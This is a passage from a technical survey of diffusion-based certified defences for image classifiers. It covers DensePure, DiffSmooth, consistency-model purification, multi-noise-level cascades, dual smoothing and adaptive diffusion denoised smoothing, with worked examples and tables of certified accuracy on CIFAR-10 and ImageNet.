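Xiao and colleagues also analyse why reverse diffusion should help. Let z be the image that enters the process, and let p(x) be the density of clean images at x, which measures how common such images are. If the diffusion model is perfect, a run that starts from z ends at a clean image x with a density proportional to

p(x)·exp(−‖x − z‖²/(2σ²)).

This is Bayes' rule again. The first factor is larger for common images, and the second is larger for images close to z. The product is zero wherever p(x) is zero, so a perfect model returns only the kind of images the classifier was trained on.

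For their main theorem, they replace the random runs with a simpler rule that always returns the clean image with the highest density. This rule prefers x to another clean image x′ whenever

(z − x)·(x′ − x) < σ²·ln(p(x)/p(x′)) + ‖x′ − x‖²/2.

For each pair of images, the inequality holds on one side of a flat boundary. The points that satisfy it against every x′ with a different label form a convex region around x. Every other image with the same label as x has its own region. By the theorem, the rule leads to the correct label exactly when z lies in at least one of these regions.

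In the example with two numbers, call 1 a cat and −1 a dog. If they are equally common, the boundary is at 0, so an attacker has to move the cat by 1 to change its label. If the cat is four times as common as the dog and σ = 1, the boundary moves to −0.69, so the attacker has to move the cat by 1.69 but the dog by only 0.31. Once σ exceeds 1.2, the rule labels even an unaltered dog a cat. The labels of rare images are therefore easier to change, especially under heavy noise.

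If all images are equally common again and we add a second cat at 0, the boundary moves from 0 to −0.5. An attacker who moves the first cat to −0.3 makes the rule return the second cat, which is the wrong picture but has the right label. Because neighbouring regions can join up in this way, Xiao and colleagues argue that the robust region may be much larger than the area around any single image.

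These results don't give a certificate for a real photograph, because nobody knows p(x) for photographs. Even if p(x) were known, finding the largest ball inside the joined regions would typically be NP-hard. A real diffusion model also only approximates the ideal process. Another theorem bounds the resulting difference between the two distributions by the model's training loss, but that loss is an average over noisy images, and an attacker can look for an image on which the model does much worse than average.

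DensePure does not follow the highest-density rule either, because its inner vote approximates the label with the most total probability, which can differ from the label of the likeliest single image. For example, suppose there are cats at 1 and 0 and a dog at −1, with z = −0.6 and σ = 1. The dog is the likeliest single image, with a probability of 45%, but the two cats together have 55%. The highest-density rule returns the dog, while a vote over enough runs returns "cat".

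The certificate itself still comes from the smoothing theorem and the label counts. The analysis only offers a reason to expect high counts.

### Certifying a base classifier that is itself random

DensePure can return different labels for the same noisy copy because its reconstructions are random. The certificate still applies, because Cohen and colleagues state their theorem for "any deterministic or random function".

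To see why, let h(z) be the probability that the base classifier returns "cat" for the input z. For a deterministic classifier, h(z) is always 0 or 1. For a random one, it can be anything in between. In both cases, the share of the vote for "cat" is the average of h over the noisy copies:

pA = average of h(x + noise).

Cohen and colleagues point to a result that holds for any function h with values between 0 and 1. If an attacker moves x by a distance r, Φ⁻¹(pA) changes by at most r/σ. Since Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, the share cannot fall to one half before r reaches σΦ⁻¹(pA), which is the usual one-sided radius.

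The sampling procedure requires one label from each noisy copy, and these labels must be independent. The 40 reconstructions of one copy all start from the same noise, so their labels tend to agree. Treating 10,000 copies with 40 labels each as 400,000 independent votes would make the confidence bound on pA too optimistic. DensePure avoids this error by reducing the 40 labels to one before the outer count.

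The inner vote enlarges the radius when most of the noisy copies lean towards the right label. Suppose a single reconstruction gets the correct label with probability 0.73 on 80% of the copies and 0.3 on the other 20%. Without the inner vote, pA is 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.64, and the radius is 0.37σ. An inner vote over 40 reconstructions per copy makes the first group almost always right and the second almost always wrong, which raises pA to 0.80 and the radius to 0.84σ. On an image where most of the copies lean towards a wrong label, the inner vote makes a wrong answer more likely.

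### How much DensePure gains

Xiao and colleagues used the same diffusion models and classifiers as the 2022 experiments and reran DDS for comparison. They certified 500 images from each dataset. The first table shows certified accuracy (%) on ImageNet at the best noise level for each radius. It also includes the original DDS results on 1,000 images.

| System on ImageNet | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
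|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, original | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| DDS, rerun for DensePure | 74.0 | 59.8 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 19.0 |
| DensePure | 77.8 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 42.2 | 25.8 |

DensePure's accuracy is about four points higher than the rerun's at radius 0.5, seven to eight points higher at 1.0 and 1.5, and eleven points higher at 2.0. At σ = 0.25, accuracy at radius 0 rises only from 82.0% to 84.0%. The inner vote therefore does more to make predictions consistent across copies of an image than to help the system recognise new images, as expected from the calculation above.

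The two sets of DDS results differ more than they should. At radius 1.5 the rerun is almost nine points higher, more than three standard errors, although at the noise level behind both figures (σ = 0.5) the two runs agree at radius 0, with 77.1% and 77.2%. On CIFAR-10 the difference goes the other way:

| System on CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, original (10,000 images) | 76.7 | 63.0 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
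| DDS, rerun for DensePure (500 images) | 73.8 | 56.2 | 41.6 | 31.0 |
| DensePure (500 images) | 76.6 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 37.4 |

The size of DensePure's lead depends on which baseline figure is used. At radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10, DensePure is more than eight points ahead of the rerun but less than two ahead of the original. On ImageNet at radius 1.5, using the original figure instead of the rerun would increase its lead from 7.6 to 16.5 points. Only comparisons within one paper are reliable here, and even then each figure has a standard error of about two points.

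DensePure seems to help weaker classifiers more. At σ = 0.25 and radius 0.75, it raised a Wide-ResNet's certified accuracy from 37% to 50% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 61% on ImageNet. The whole percentages suggest a smaller sample, but the pattern fits the earlier finding that convolutional networks benefit most from sharp images.

Xiao and colleagues also varied the number of reconstructions per copy and the number of denoising steps. More reconstructions gave better certificates, though the gains had almost levelled off at 40. Going from two denoising steps to five or ten raised certified accuracy when the inner vote was used, but more steps lowered it when the vote was left out. They suspect that additional steps improve the picture but also add randomness, so a single reconstruction is more likely to show the wrong class. This agrees with what Carlini and colleagues had found, and it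 identifies reliance on one random reconstruction as the problem.

DensePure still beat DDS when it used ten reconstructions of two steps each, a twentieth of the full number of diffusion calls. It did so with two convolutional ImageNet classifiers at all three noise levels.

### DiffSmooth: denoise once, then add a little noise

Zhang and colleagues designed DiffSmooth to get a similar benefit without repeating the diffusion step, which takes far longer than classification. It denoises each noisy copy once. It then makes m versions of the denoised image, each with its own light Gaussian noise, and averages the classifier's probabilities over them. The class with the highest average becomes the single label for that copy:

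label = the class with the highest average of F(denoised image + new noise) over m draws.

The main experiments use m = 21. The new noise has standard deviation σ′, which is at most the smoothing noise level σ and often much smaller. As with DensePure, these steps are all part of a random base classifier, so the same theorem applies.

The classifier F must be trained on noisy images, at a noise level close to σ′. Such a classifier is suited to images with some noise, and the new noise also hides small errors left by the denoiser. If σ is 1.0 and σ′ is 0.5, the system in effect replaces heavy noise with noise half as strong before classification. Zhang and colleagues set the new noise 0.01 to 0.03 above the classifier's training level to offset the extra smoothness of denoised images.

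DiffSmooth supports its design with two theorems. The first bounds the distance between the output of full reverse diffusion and the original image, but the bound is too loose to explain the results. One of its terms is the length of the noise in the input, and another is at least σ√d, where d is the number of colour values. For an ImageNet image at σ = 0.25, these two terms add up to at least about 194. A uniform mid-grey image is never further than that from any photograph, so it would also satisfy the bound.

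The second theorem is about one-shot denoising. It compares the output with the average clean image, weighted by probability, that an ideal reverse process would produce from the same input:

‖one-shot estimate − average clean image‖ ≤ c_t·ℓ_t.

Here ℓ_t is the diffusion model's weighted squared error in predicting the noise for that input, and c_t depends only on the noise schedule. The smaller the error, the closer the estimate must be to the average. Zhang and colleagues add that this average should have the right label if similar images with that label are common enough.

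The error cannot reach zero when several clean images could have produced the input. In the example with the two numbers, a network that returns the exact average, 0.46, still has a squared error because the true image is either 1 or −1. The bound therefore stays above zero even for a perfect network. It supports the view that one-shot denoising is averaging, but it does not show that a classifier will classify the average correctly.

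### Which parts of DiffSmooth matter

DiffSmooth's best ImageNet results come from the noise-trained BEiT-Large of Zhang and colleagues. The table compares three ways of using this classifier by their certified accuracy (%) on 500 images, at the best settings for each radius.

| Noise-trained BEiT-Large | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 82.0 | 70.2 | 51.8 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 17.0 |
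| One-shot denoiser, no new noise | 76.2 | 60.2 | 43.8 | 31.8 | 22.0 | 12.2 |
| DiffSmooth | 83.8 | 77.2 | 63.2 | 53.0 | 37.6 | 24.8 |

Putting a denoiser in front of a noise-trained classifier lowers its certified accuracy at every radius, by ten points at radius 0.5, because the classifier was trained on noisy images and now receives smooth ones. DiffSmooth adds light noise after the denoiser, which raises certified accuracy to seven points above that of the noise-trained classifier alone at radius 0.5 and almost 15 points above it at radius 1.5.

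The new noise doesn't help without the denoiser, because the noisy images already have as much noise as the classifier can handle. When Zhang and colleagues added it directly to the noisy copies of ImageNet images at σ = 0.5, the certified accuracy of a ResNet-50 at radius 0.5 fell from 45.2% to 23.8% with σ′ = 0.25, and to 1.6% with σ′ = 0.5.

The best amount of new noise, σ′, depends on the radius. With BEiT-Large at σ = 1.0, setting σ′ to 0.12 gave certified accuracy of 62.2% at radius 0 and 18.6% at radius 3.0. Raising σ′ to 1.0 gave 50.8% and 24.8%. More new noise reduces accuracy somewhat but makes the answers more consistent. Certified accuracy also rose with the number of draws, and five draws gave much of the benefit. The comparison slightly favours DiffSmooth, because each of its entries is the best of up to nine combinations of σ and σ′, while the competing systems had at most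 three settings each.

DiffSmooth also improved smaller classifiers. A ResNet-50 adversarially trained on noisy images (SmoothAdv) had a certified accuracy of 52.6% at radius 0.5 and 34.6% at radius 1.5. With the same kind of classifier, DiffSmooth reached 59.2% and 39.6%. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, it raised the certified accuracy of a ResNet-110 trained on plain Gaussian noise from 42.8% to 59.2%.

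DiffSmooth calls the classifier 21 times per noisy copy, so some of its advantage might come from the extra calls. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared it with DDS at 10,000 classifier calls per image. DDS used 10,000 noisy copies, while DiffSmooth used 2,000 copies with five draws each and so needed only a fifth of the diffusion calls.

| BEiT-Large, 10,000 classifier calls | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
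|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDS, ordinary classifier | 82.8 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| DiffSmooth, noise-trained classifier | 83.0 | 75.6 | 60.0 | 40.1 | 34.9 |

DiffSmooth keeps most of its advantage at radii 0.5 and 1.0, but at 1.5 its lead shrinks from 15 points to two. The drop comes from the sampling ceiling, which limits the certified radius to about 1.35 with only 2,000 copies and σ = 0.5. To reach 1.5, DiffSmooth has to switch to σ = 1.0, where it classifies fewer images correctly.

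The DDS figures in this comparison are again the original ones from 2022. The full version of DiffSmooth leads them by 15 points at radius 1.5, but it would lead the DDS rerun done for DensePure by six. DiffSmooth's lead over the noise-trained BEiT-Large without a denoiser is better evidence, because the same team measured both.

### What each method requires

DiffSmooth lacks the main advantage of denoised smoothing, which is that the classifier needs no retraining. BEiT-Large, for example, had to be trained for 30 epochs on ImageNet at each noise level. If a classifier has already been trained on noise, however, DiffSmooth improves its certificates without further training.

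DensePure leaves the classifier unchanged and has slightly higher certified accuracy than DiffSmooth on ImageNet, at 77.8% against 77.2% for a radius of 0.5 and 54.6% against 53.0% for 1.5. These gaps are smaller than the sampling error, and Zhang and colleagues did not include DensePure among their baselines, so the evidence is too weak to rank the two methods by accuracy. DensePure requires much more computation, with 400 times as many diffusion calls per noisy copy.

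### Sharp images from a single call

The success of the deterministic sampler suggested a third approach, producing a sharp image without randomness or many steps. Li and colleagues do this in Consistency Purification, which puts a consistency model in front of a frozen classifier as the denoiser. Training starts from an ordinary diffusion model and the paths along which a deterministic sampler would move noisy images. The consistency model learns to jump from any point on such a path straight to the path's end, so one call replaces the whole sequence of steps.

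A deterministic sampler is designed to reproduce the overall mix of images, so it does not always choose the most likely one. Suppose that in the example with two numbers, 1 is four times as common as −1, and σ = 1. The sampler must send one fifth of all noisy values to −1, so it turns values below about −0.45 into −1. The value −0.6 therefore becomes −1, although the original is slightly more likely to have been 1 (55%). Li and colleagues warn more generally that a sharp, realistic output may not have the same meaning as the original.

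They therefore fine-tune the consistency model to keep its output close to the original image. Their theoretical argument uses Markov's inequality. If the average distance between original and denoised images is T, at most a fraction T/r of the denoised images can lie further than r from the original. For example, if T is 2 and a classifier tolerates errors of up to 10, at most 20% of the denoised images can exceed that tolerance. This bound holds for any denoiser. It gives a reason to reduce T but does not provide a certificate.

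The fine-tuning itself uses LPIPS, a perceptual measure of distance, because fine-tuning on squared pixel error brought the blur back. The difference shows in FID, a score that is lower when a set of images resembles real ones more closely. At σ = 0.25, fine-tuning on squared error raised FID from 60.3 to 102.1, while fine-tuning on LPIPS lowered it to 20.5.

The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, on 500 CIFAR-10 images. All rows use the same vision Transformer and 10,000 noisy copies. EDM is the diffusion model by Karras and colleagues from which the consistency model was derived.

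| Denoiser | Calls | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model used in DDS, one-shot | One | 87.6 | 73.6 | 55.6 | 39.2 | 29.6 |
| EDM, one-shot | One | 87.4 | 76.2 | 58.8 | 40.8 | 32.4 |
| EDM, deterministic sampler | Several | 89.6 | 77.0 | 60.4 | 42.6 | 34.0 |
| Consistency model | One | 90.4 | 77.2 | 59.8 | 42.8 | 33.2 |
| Consistency model, fine-tuned | One | 90.2 | 79.4 | 62.4 | 43.8 | 35.4 |

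The second and third rows compare the certified accuracy of one-shot denoising and the deterministic sampler, using the same diffusion model. The sampler is ahead at every radius, but by less than two points from 0.25 upwards. This is in line with the small gain that Carlini and colleagues saw for the Transformer. The consistency model matches the sampler with a single call, and fine-tuning adds one to three points. At radius 0.5, almost half of the total 6.8-point gain over the first row comes from using a better diffusion model. With 500 images, most of the individual gains are within sampling error.

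Unlike the methods that adapt the classifier, fine-tuning the denoiser needs neither labels nor access to the classifier. The same denoiser also worked with two convolutional networks. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning the classifier instead gave about the same certified accuracy (63.4% at radius 0.5), and doing both gave 64.8%.

DensePure had reached 64.6% at the same radius without fine-tuning, and it was further ahead at 0.75, with 50.4% against 43.8%. The DDS baselines in the two papers are within about two points of each other, so the comparison is fairer than most. But DensePure used ten times as many noisy copies, which matters at 0.75 because 10,000 copies at σ = 0.25 cannot certify a radius above 0.80.

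The evidence on larger images is limited. No suitable consistency model was publicly available for full-size ImageNet images, and training one was too expensive, so Li and colleagues tested 100 images shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, with noise levels of at most 0.25. At radius 0.25, certified accuracy was 15% with one-shot denoising, 19% with the consistency model and 21% after fine-tuning.

*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) extends the idea of consistency along a path and does not produce a denoised image. It trains one network to map clean and noisy images on the same diffusion path to matching representations, and to predict the label from them in a single step. The paper reports better certificates than classical randomized smoothing, with a fraction of the computation required by methods that use a diffusion model. Because the new network is itself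 the classifier, it cannot certify an existing classifier.

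## Using several noise levels with one diffusion model

The systems described so far use the same noise level for every image. A low level limits the radius they can certify, while a high one makes many images unrecognisable. Some images can also be classified correctly with more noise than others. On CIFAR-10, classifiers still label most noisy copies of ships correctly at much higher noise levels than for most other classes, possibly because the sea in the background helps identify the ship.

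Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, object to the usual practice of reporting the best noise level for each radius, because a deployed system would have to choose a suitable level for each image itself. Diffusion models make it practical to use several levels, since one model can denoise at all of them without retraining. But it is difficult to choose the level in a way that an attacker cannot exploit.

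### Why the image cannot simply choose its own noise level

Suppose a system inspects an image x, picks σ = 1.0 for it, runs the vote and calculates a radius of 2.0. The formula for the radius assumes that the votes at x and at an attacked image x + δ use the same noise. If the perturbation makes the system pick σ = 0.25 instead, the theorem guarantees nothing about the vote at x + δ. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) raises this concern about several earlier methods.

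Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how far the noise levels of an image and its neighbour may differ before every certificate fails. For a CIFAR-10 image whose top label gets 99.9% of the votes, the certificate cannot cover a neighbour whose noise level is below 95.3% of the image's own. On ImageNet the limit is 99.4%, so a level of 0.5 could fall no lower than 0.497. The levels must be even closer to certify a useful radius.

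The reason is that noisy copies of an image lie in a thin shell around it. On CIFAR-10, the shell has a radius of about 55σ and a thickness of less than σ. Lowering σ by 5% moves the shell inwards by almost 3σ, so the old and new shells barely overlap. A base classifier could then label nearly all of one shell "cat" and nearly all of the other "dog", even though the image is the same.

Súkeník and colleagues also built a valid method that varies σ very slowly from image to image, but the small variation brought only limited benefits. Jeong and Shin's cascade is not subject to the restriction because it never compares votes taken at different noise levels.

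### A cascade that starts with the most noise

The cascade uses a fixed list of noise levels, typically 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25. For each image, it takes these steps:

1. Run the vote at the highest level.
2. If one label has more than half of the votes, return that label and stop.
3. Otherwise, move to the next lower level and vote again.
4. If no level produces a majority, abstain.

Every image faces the same list in the same order, so an attacker can change the outcome only by changing the votes. Suppose that the cascade stops at level σ_k with label A, which has a share p of the votes there. For each higher level σ_j and each other label c, let q_jc be the share that c received. The certified radius is

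R is the smaller of σ_k·Φ⁻¹(p) and the minimum of σ_j·Φ⁻¹(1 − q_jc) over all higher levels j and all labels c other than A.

The first quantity is the usual radius at the accepting level. The second is the length of the shortest move that could give another label a majority at a higher level and so stop the cascade too early. Both follow because a move of length r changes Φ⁻¹ of any label's share by at most r/σ. If the move instead gives A a majority at a higher level, the cascade stops sooner but returns the same answer. The levels below σ_k do not matter.

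For example, suppose a cascade with noise levels 1.0 and 0.25 classifies a picture of a dog. At σ = 1.0, "dog" gets 45% of the votes, "wolf" gets 30%, and many other labels share the rest. No label has a majority, so the cascade moves down to σ = 0.25, where "dog" gets 97.7%. This level accepts the label and gives a radius of 0.25 × 2 = 0.50. To raise "wolf" from 30% to a majority at σ = 1.0, an attacker would have to move the image by at least 1.0 × Φ⁻¹(0.7) = 0.52. The certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.50.

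If "wolf" instead gets 45% at σ = 1.0 and "dog" gets 30%, an attacker might need to move the input by only Φ⁻¹(0.55) = 0.13. The certified radius then drops to 0.13, even though "dog" has the same probability as before at the lower noise level. If "wolf" got 55%, it would win outright and the cascade would never reach the lower level.

When the procedure estimates these shares from samples, it uses the usual lower confidence bound for the winner and, at the higher levels, upper confidence bounds for the rival labels. It also divides the permitted error probability among the levels it has visited, so the total for the certificate stays within the usual limit of 0.001.

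The cascade keeps every label and radius certified at its highest noise level, and can add certificates for images rejected there. But it may stop before reaching a level that would give a larger radius. If "dog" gets 60% of the votes at σ = 1.0 and 99% at σ = 0.25, the cascade accepts the first result, with a radius of 0.25, although the second would have given 0.58.

Jeong and Shin describe an alternative that runs every level and picks the label with the largest radius. Its certified radius is half the gap between the chosen label's value of σΦ⁻¹(share) and the highest value of any other label at any level. In the last example, if "wolf" has 30% at σ = 1.0 and no other competing label has a higher value, the certified radius is about 0.55. This method needs a full vote at every level for every image, whereas the cascade with three levels took only about 1.5 times as long as a single vote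 on average on CIFAR-10. Jeong and Shin therefore preferred the cascade.

### Over-smoothing and over-confidence

A cascade works well if the classifier abstains at each noise level where it would be wrong. Jeong and Shin therefore divide the errors of a smoothed classifier into two kinds. In over-smoothing, the noise destroys so much information that no label gets a majority, and the cascade can correct this by trying a lower noise level. In over-confidence, a wrong label gets a majority and the cascade accepts it. A denoiser can cause this if it learned to associate a background with one class and keeps restoring that class from the noise.

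To reduce over-confidence, Jeong and Shin fine-tune the diffusion model and leave the classifier frozen. They keep the model's ordinary training loss and add two terms:

- The Brier loss is the squared distance between the classifier's probabilities for a denoised copy and the perfect answer, which is 1 for the true label and 0 for the rest. It skips copies that the classifier confidently assigns to a wrong class, since these may be realistic pictures of something else.
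- The anti-consistency loss applies when two noisy copies of an image receive the same wrong label. It leaves the first prediction alone and penalises the sum of squared probabilities in the second, which pushes them towards an even spread.

The second term encourages the model to produce varied images when it cannot recover the original, rather than teaching it the right answer, so that the wrong votes are spread across classes and the cascade moves on to the next noise level. The table shows how the errors changed on CIFAR-10, in per cent of test images, along with the average certified radius.

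| System on CIFAR-10 | No majority | Majority for a wrong label | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 1.0 alone | 43.8 | 7.6 | 0.498 |
| Cascade | 5.0 | 14.5 | 0.579 |
| Cascade, anti-consistency loss only | 4.7 | 11.4 | 0.566 |
| Cascade, both losses | 3.6 | 16.8 | 0.645 |

The cascade removes most of the over-smoothing but nearly doubles the over-confidence, because each additional noise level gives a wrong label another chance to be chosen. The anti-consistency loss reduces over-confidence as intended, but adding the Brier loss raises it above its starting level. On this dataset, the full method therefore gives larger radii but not fewer confident mistakes.

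Fine-tuning the diffusion model worked about as well as fine-tuning the classifier. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, either one alone raised the average radius from 0.639 to 0.664, and doing both raised it to 0.673. One fine-tuned diffusion model works for all noise levels, while a classifier must be fine-tuned separately for each. Jeong and Shin say their approach also suits classifiers hidden behind an API, but the two losses require derivatives through the classifier, so training with a hidden classifier would require a surrogate or estimated derivatives.

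Sharing one denoiser also seems to help predictions at different noise levels agree. Jeong and Shin built cascades from classifiers trained separately on each noise level. These cascades had a certified accuracy at radius 0 of 71% with plain noise training and 58% with a method that rewards consistent predictions, compared with 80.5% for a cascade using the shared, unmodified diffusion model.

### What the cascade gains on ImageNet

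For ImageNet, Jeong and Shin used the same diffusion model as Carlini and colleagues. Their classifier was ViT-B/16, a medium-sized vision Transformer trained first on image-caption pairs (a method called CLIP) and then on ImageNet. It had 85.2% accuracy on clean photographs. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

| System on ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
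| σ = 0.25 alone | 78.8 | 61.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 alone | 65.8 | 52.2 | 38.6 | 23.6 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 alone | 30.6 | 25.8 | 20.6 | 17.0 | 12.6 |
| Cascade from 1.0 to 0.25 | 69.0 | 42.4 | 26.6 | 19.0 | 14.6 |
| The same, fine-tuned diffusion model | 72.5 | 44.0 | 27.5 | 19.9 | 14.1 |

Jeong and Shin emphasise the comparison with σ = 1.0 alone. Accuracy at radius 0, which they call clean accuracy, rises from 30.6% to 72.5%, while certified accuracy at radius 2.0 rises from 12.6% to 14.1%. The cascade accounts for 38 of the 42 points gained at radius 0, and fine-tuning adds the rest. However, the 30.6% baseline was unusually low. Carlini and colleagues had reached 60.0% at the same noise level with the larger BEiT classifier, which leaves less room for improvement.

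The rise from 12.6% to 14.6% at radius 2.0 must reflect chance or some difference in the test set-up, not the cascade. With 10,000 copies, only σ = 1.0 can certify that radius, and at that level the cascade accepts the same answers as the single-level system.

A single noise level of σ = 0.5 certifies more images than the cascade, by ten percentage points at radius 0.5, twelve at 1.0 and almost five at 1.5. The cascade certifies fewer because too many images stop at σ = 1.0 with a slim majority. A shorter cascade, from σ = 0.5 to 0.25, avoids much of this loss. It scored 75.0% at radius 0, nine points above σ = 0.5 alone, and stayed within a point of it at the other radii, but it cannot certify a radius of 2.0.

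Requiring a larger majority also makes the cascade move down more often. On CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 50% to 60% improved certified accuracy at radius 0 from 81.1% to 83.9% but lowered it at radius 1.0 from 21.7% to 16.9%. (The radius shrinks because an attacker then has to push the winning share down only to 60%.)

### Dual smoothing: a second vote chooses the level

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) address the cascade's bias toward high noise by training a network to choose the noise level σ. Their key theorem shows that σ need not be the same everywhere for the ordinary certificate to hold, as long as it is constant within the certified ball around the image. The theorem has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

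Earlier methods had kept σ constant around each test image by storing the regions during testing, so a prediction could depend on which images had come before. Sun and colleagues instead treat the choice of level as a classification problem and certify it by smoothing. The system runs two votes:

1. Add noise at a fixed level, usually 1.0, to many copies of the image. Denoise each copy and let a small network pick a level from a short list. The most common pick becomes σ, and the usual formula gives a radius R_σ within which this choice cannot change.
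2. Run ordinary diffusion denoised smoothing at the chosen σ. This gives a label and a second radius R_c.

The certified radius is the smaller of R_σ and R_c. Suppose σ = 0.5 gets 84.1% of the first vote, so R_σ is 1.0. If 99.87% of the copies in the second vote get the same label, R_c is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, but the system can certify only 1.0 because a larger attack might change the noise level.

Either vote can fail, so each receives half of the permitted error probability. This lowers the radius only slightly, for example from 2.290 to 2.288 at σ = 1.0 with 100,000 copies and 99% agreement.

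To train the chooser, Sun and colleagues certify each training image at every candidate level, using 100 noisy copies. The training target weights each level in proportion to e raised to the radius certified there. Radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 at the three levels give weights of 14%, 71% and 14%, so the right choice matters a lot. Radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 give almost equal weights, and a wrong choice does little harm. A further loss term encourages the chooser to give the same answer on different noisy copies, which enlarges R_σ. The diffusion model stays unchanged, but producing the targets for ImageNet still took 128 GPUs about 42 hours.

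The next table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. The single-level and dual systems use BEiT-Large, and the cascade and dual systems choose between noise levels of 0.5 and 1.0.

| System on ImageNet | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 alone | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 alone | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Cascade, fine-tuned diffusion model | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
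| Dual smoothing | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Dual smoothing, fine-tuned classifier | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

After fine-tuning, dual smoothing beats the cascade by five points at radius 0.5, seven at 1.0 and three at 1.5. Sun and colleagues report these as relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1%. At radius 2.0, dual smoothing is eight points behind, probably because it then needs two nearly unanimous votes under heavy noise, while the cascade needs only one.

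Neither method beats σ = 0.5 alone at radii 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5, and the single-level system used no fine-tuning. The fine-tuned dual system is at most about four points less accurate at those radii, and it certifies 17% of images at radius 2.0, where σ = 0.5 certifies none. On CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 alone also has higher certified accuracy than fine-tuned dual smoothing up to radius 1.25. Adaptive noise therefore does more to extend the radii a system can certify than to raise its accuracy at smaller radii.

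On CIFAR-10, adding 0.75 to the candidate noise levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 lowered certified accuracy at every radius tested, perhaps because the choice of level is less consistent when there are more options. Limiting the list to 0.25 and 0.5 worked better at small radii. Without fine-tuning of the classifier, that version certified 78.4% of images at radius 0 and 48.4% at radius 0.5, compared with 73.5% and 49.5% for σ = 0.5 alone.

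The theorem also allows a different classifier at each noise level. The first vote can then determine whether an image goes to a classifier specialized for light or heavy noise. Sun and colleagues found that improving these classifiers also improved the combined system.

### Spreading one noise budget over many steps

Shpilevskiy and colleagues adapt the denoising instead of the noise level. Ordinary diffusion denoised smoothing adds all the noise to the image at once. Their method, adaptive diffusion denoised smoothing (ADDS), starts from pure noise and uses the image repeatedly as the diffusion model generates a picture. The total noise level σ is the same for every image, but ADDS spreads it over steps that can depend on the picture generated so far.

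At each step, ADDS pulls the diffusion model's estimate of the clean picture towards the real input x:

guided estimate = (1 − s)·estimate + s·x.

The experiments used a guidance strength s of 0.8 or 0.9. As in ordinary reverse diffusion, the next noisy picture is a weighted sum of the guided estimate and the current picture, plus fresh noise with standard deviation σ_t. The weight of the guided estimate, a_t, depends only on the noise schedule. An attacker who changes x by a distance r shifts the result of this step by a_t·s·r, and the fresh noise partly hides the shift.

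Differential privacy provides a way to add up such effects. In its Gaussian version, a step has a privacy loss of μ if telling two inputs apart from its output is no easier than telling apart two bell curves with standard deviation 1 whose centres are μ apart. Adding noise of level σ directly to an image has a loss of r/σ for a perturbation of length r. A guided step has a loss of a_t·s·r/σ_t, and the losses combine through their squares:

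total loss = √(sum of the squared losses of all steps).

For example, two independent noisy copies of an image, each with noise 1.41σ, have the same total loss as one copy with noise σ, because averaging the two reduces the noise to σ. If the total loss of all the guided steps is at most r/σ, the winning label's share of the votes can't fall faster than in ordinary smoothing. The usual formula therefore gives the certified radius, with σ as the total noise level.

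*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) had already certified sequences of steps that depend on earlier results, but the noise in each step had to be fixed beforehand. In ADDS, the diffusion model sets σ_t during the process, separately for each colour value. A privacy filter makes this safe by giving each colour value a budget of 1/σ² and subtracting (a_t·s/σ_t)² for every guided step. When too little remains for a full step, ADDS weakens the guidance to use up the rest and then stops using the image. Any later denoising uses only information the system already has, so it cannot increase the privacy loss.

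When the budget runs out, the picture contains less noise than the copy that one-shot denoising starts from. But the diffusion model generated some of its content, so a blurred image of a dog may have become a sharp image of a cat. ADDS can finish with more random reverse diffusion or with a one-shot estimate. It can also repeat the random finish five times and take a vote, as DensePure does.

The table compares ADDS (run with 20 denoising steps), DensePure and the group's rerun of one-shot denoising on 250 ImageNet images. It gives the percentage of images certified with the correct label at any radius.

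| System | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot diffusion denoised smoothing | 62.0 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
| DensePure, one run per copy | 57.6 | 40.0 | 25.6 |
| DensePure, five votes per copy | 61.6 | 45.6 | 31.2 |
| ADDS, one random finish | 58.8 | 40.8 | 27.6 |
| ADDS, five votes per copy | 60.4 | 46.8 | 32.0 |
| ADDS, one-shot finish | 61.2 | 44.8 | 31.2 |

At σ = 1.0, one-shot denoising remains the best method. At the two higher levels, ADDS with five votes certifies eight and five percentage points more images than one-shot denoising, but it leads DensePure with five votes by only two or three of the 250 images, or about one point. The standard error is about three points. The one-shot finish is more promising because it comes within a point of DensePure's five-vote results without repeating the denoising. It also had the best accuracy without certification, with 60.0%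 against 55.2% for one-shot denoising at σ = 1.5.

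## Diffusion models used directly as certified classifiers

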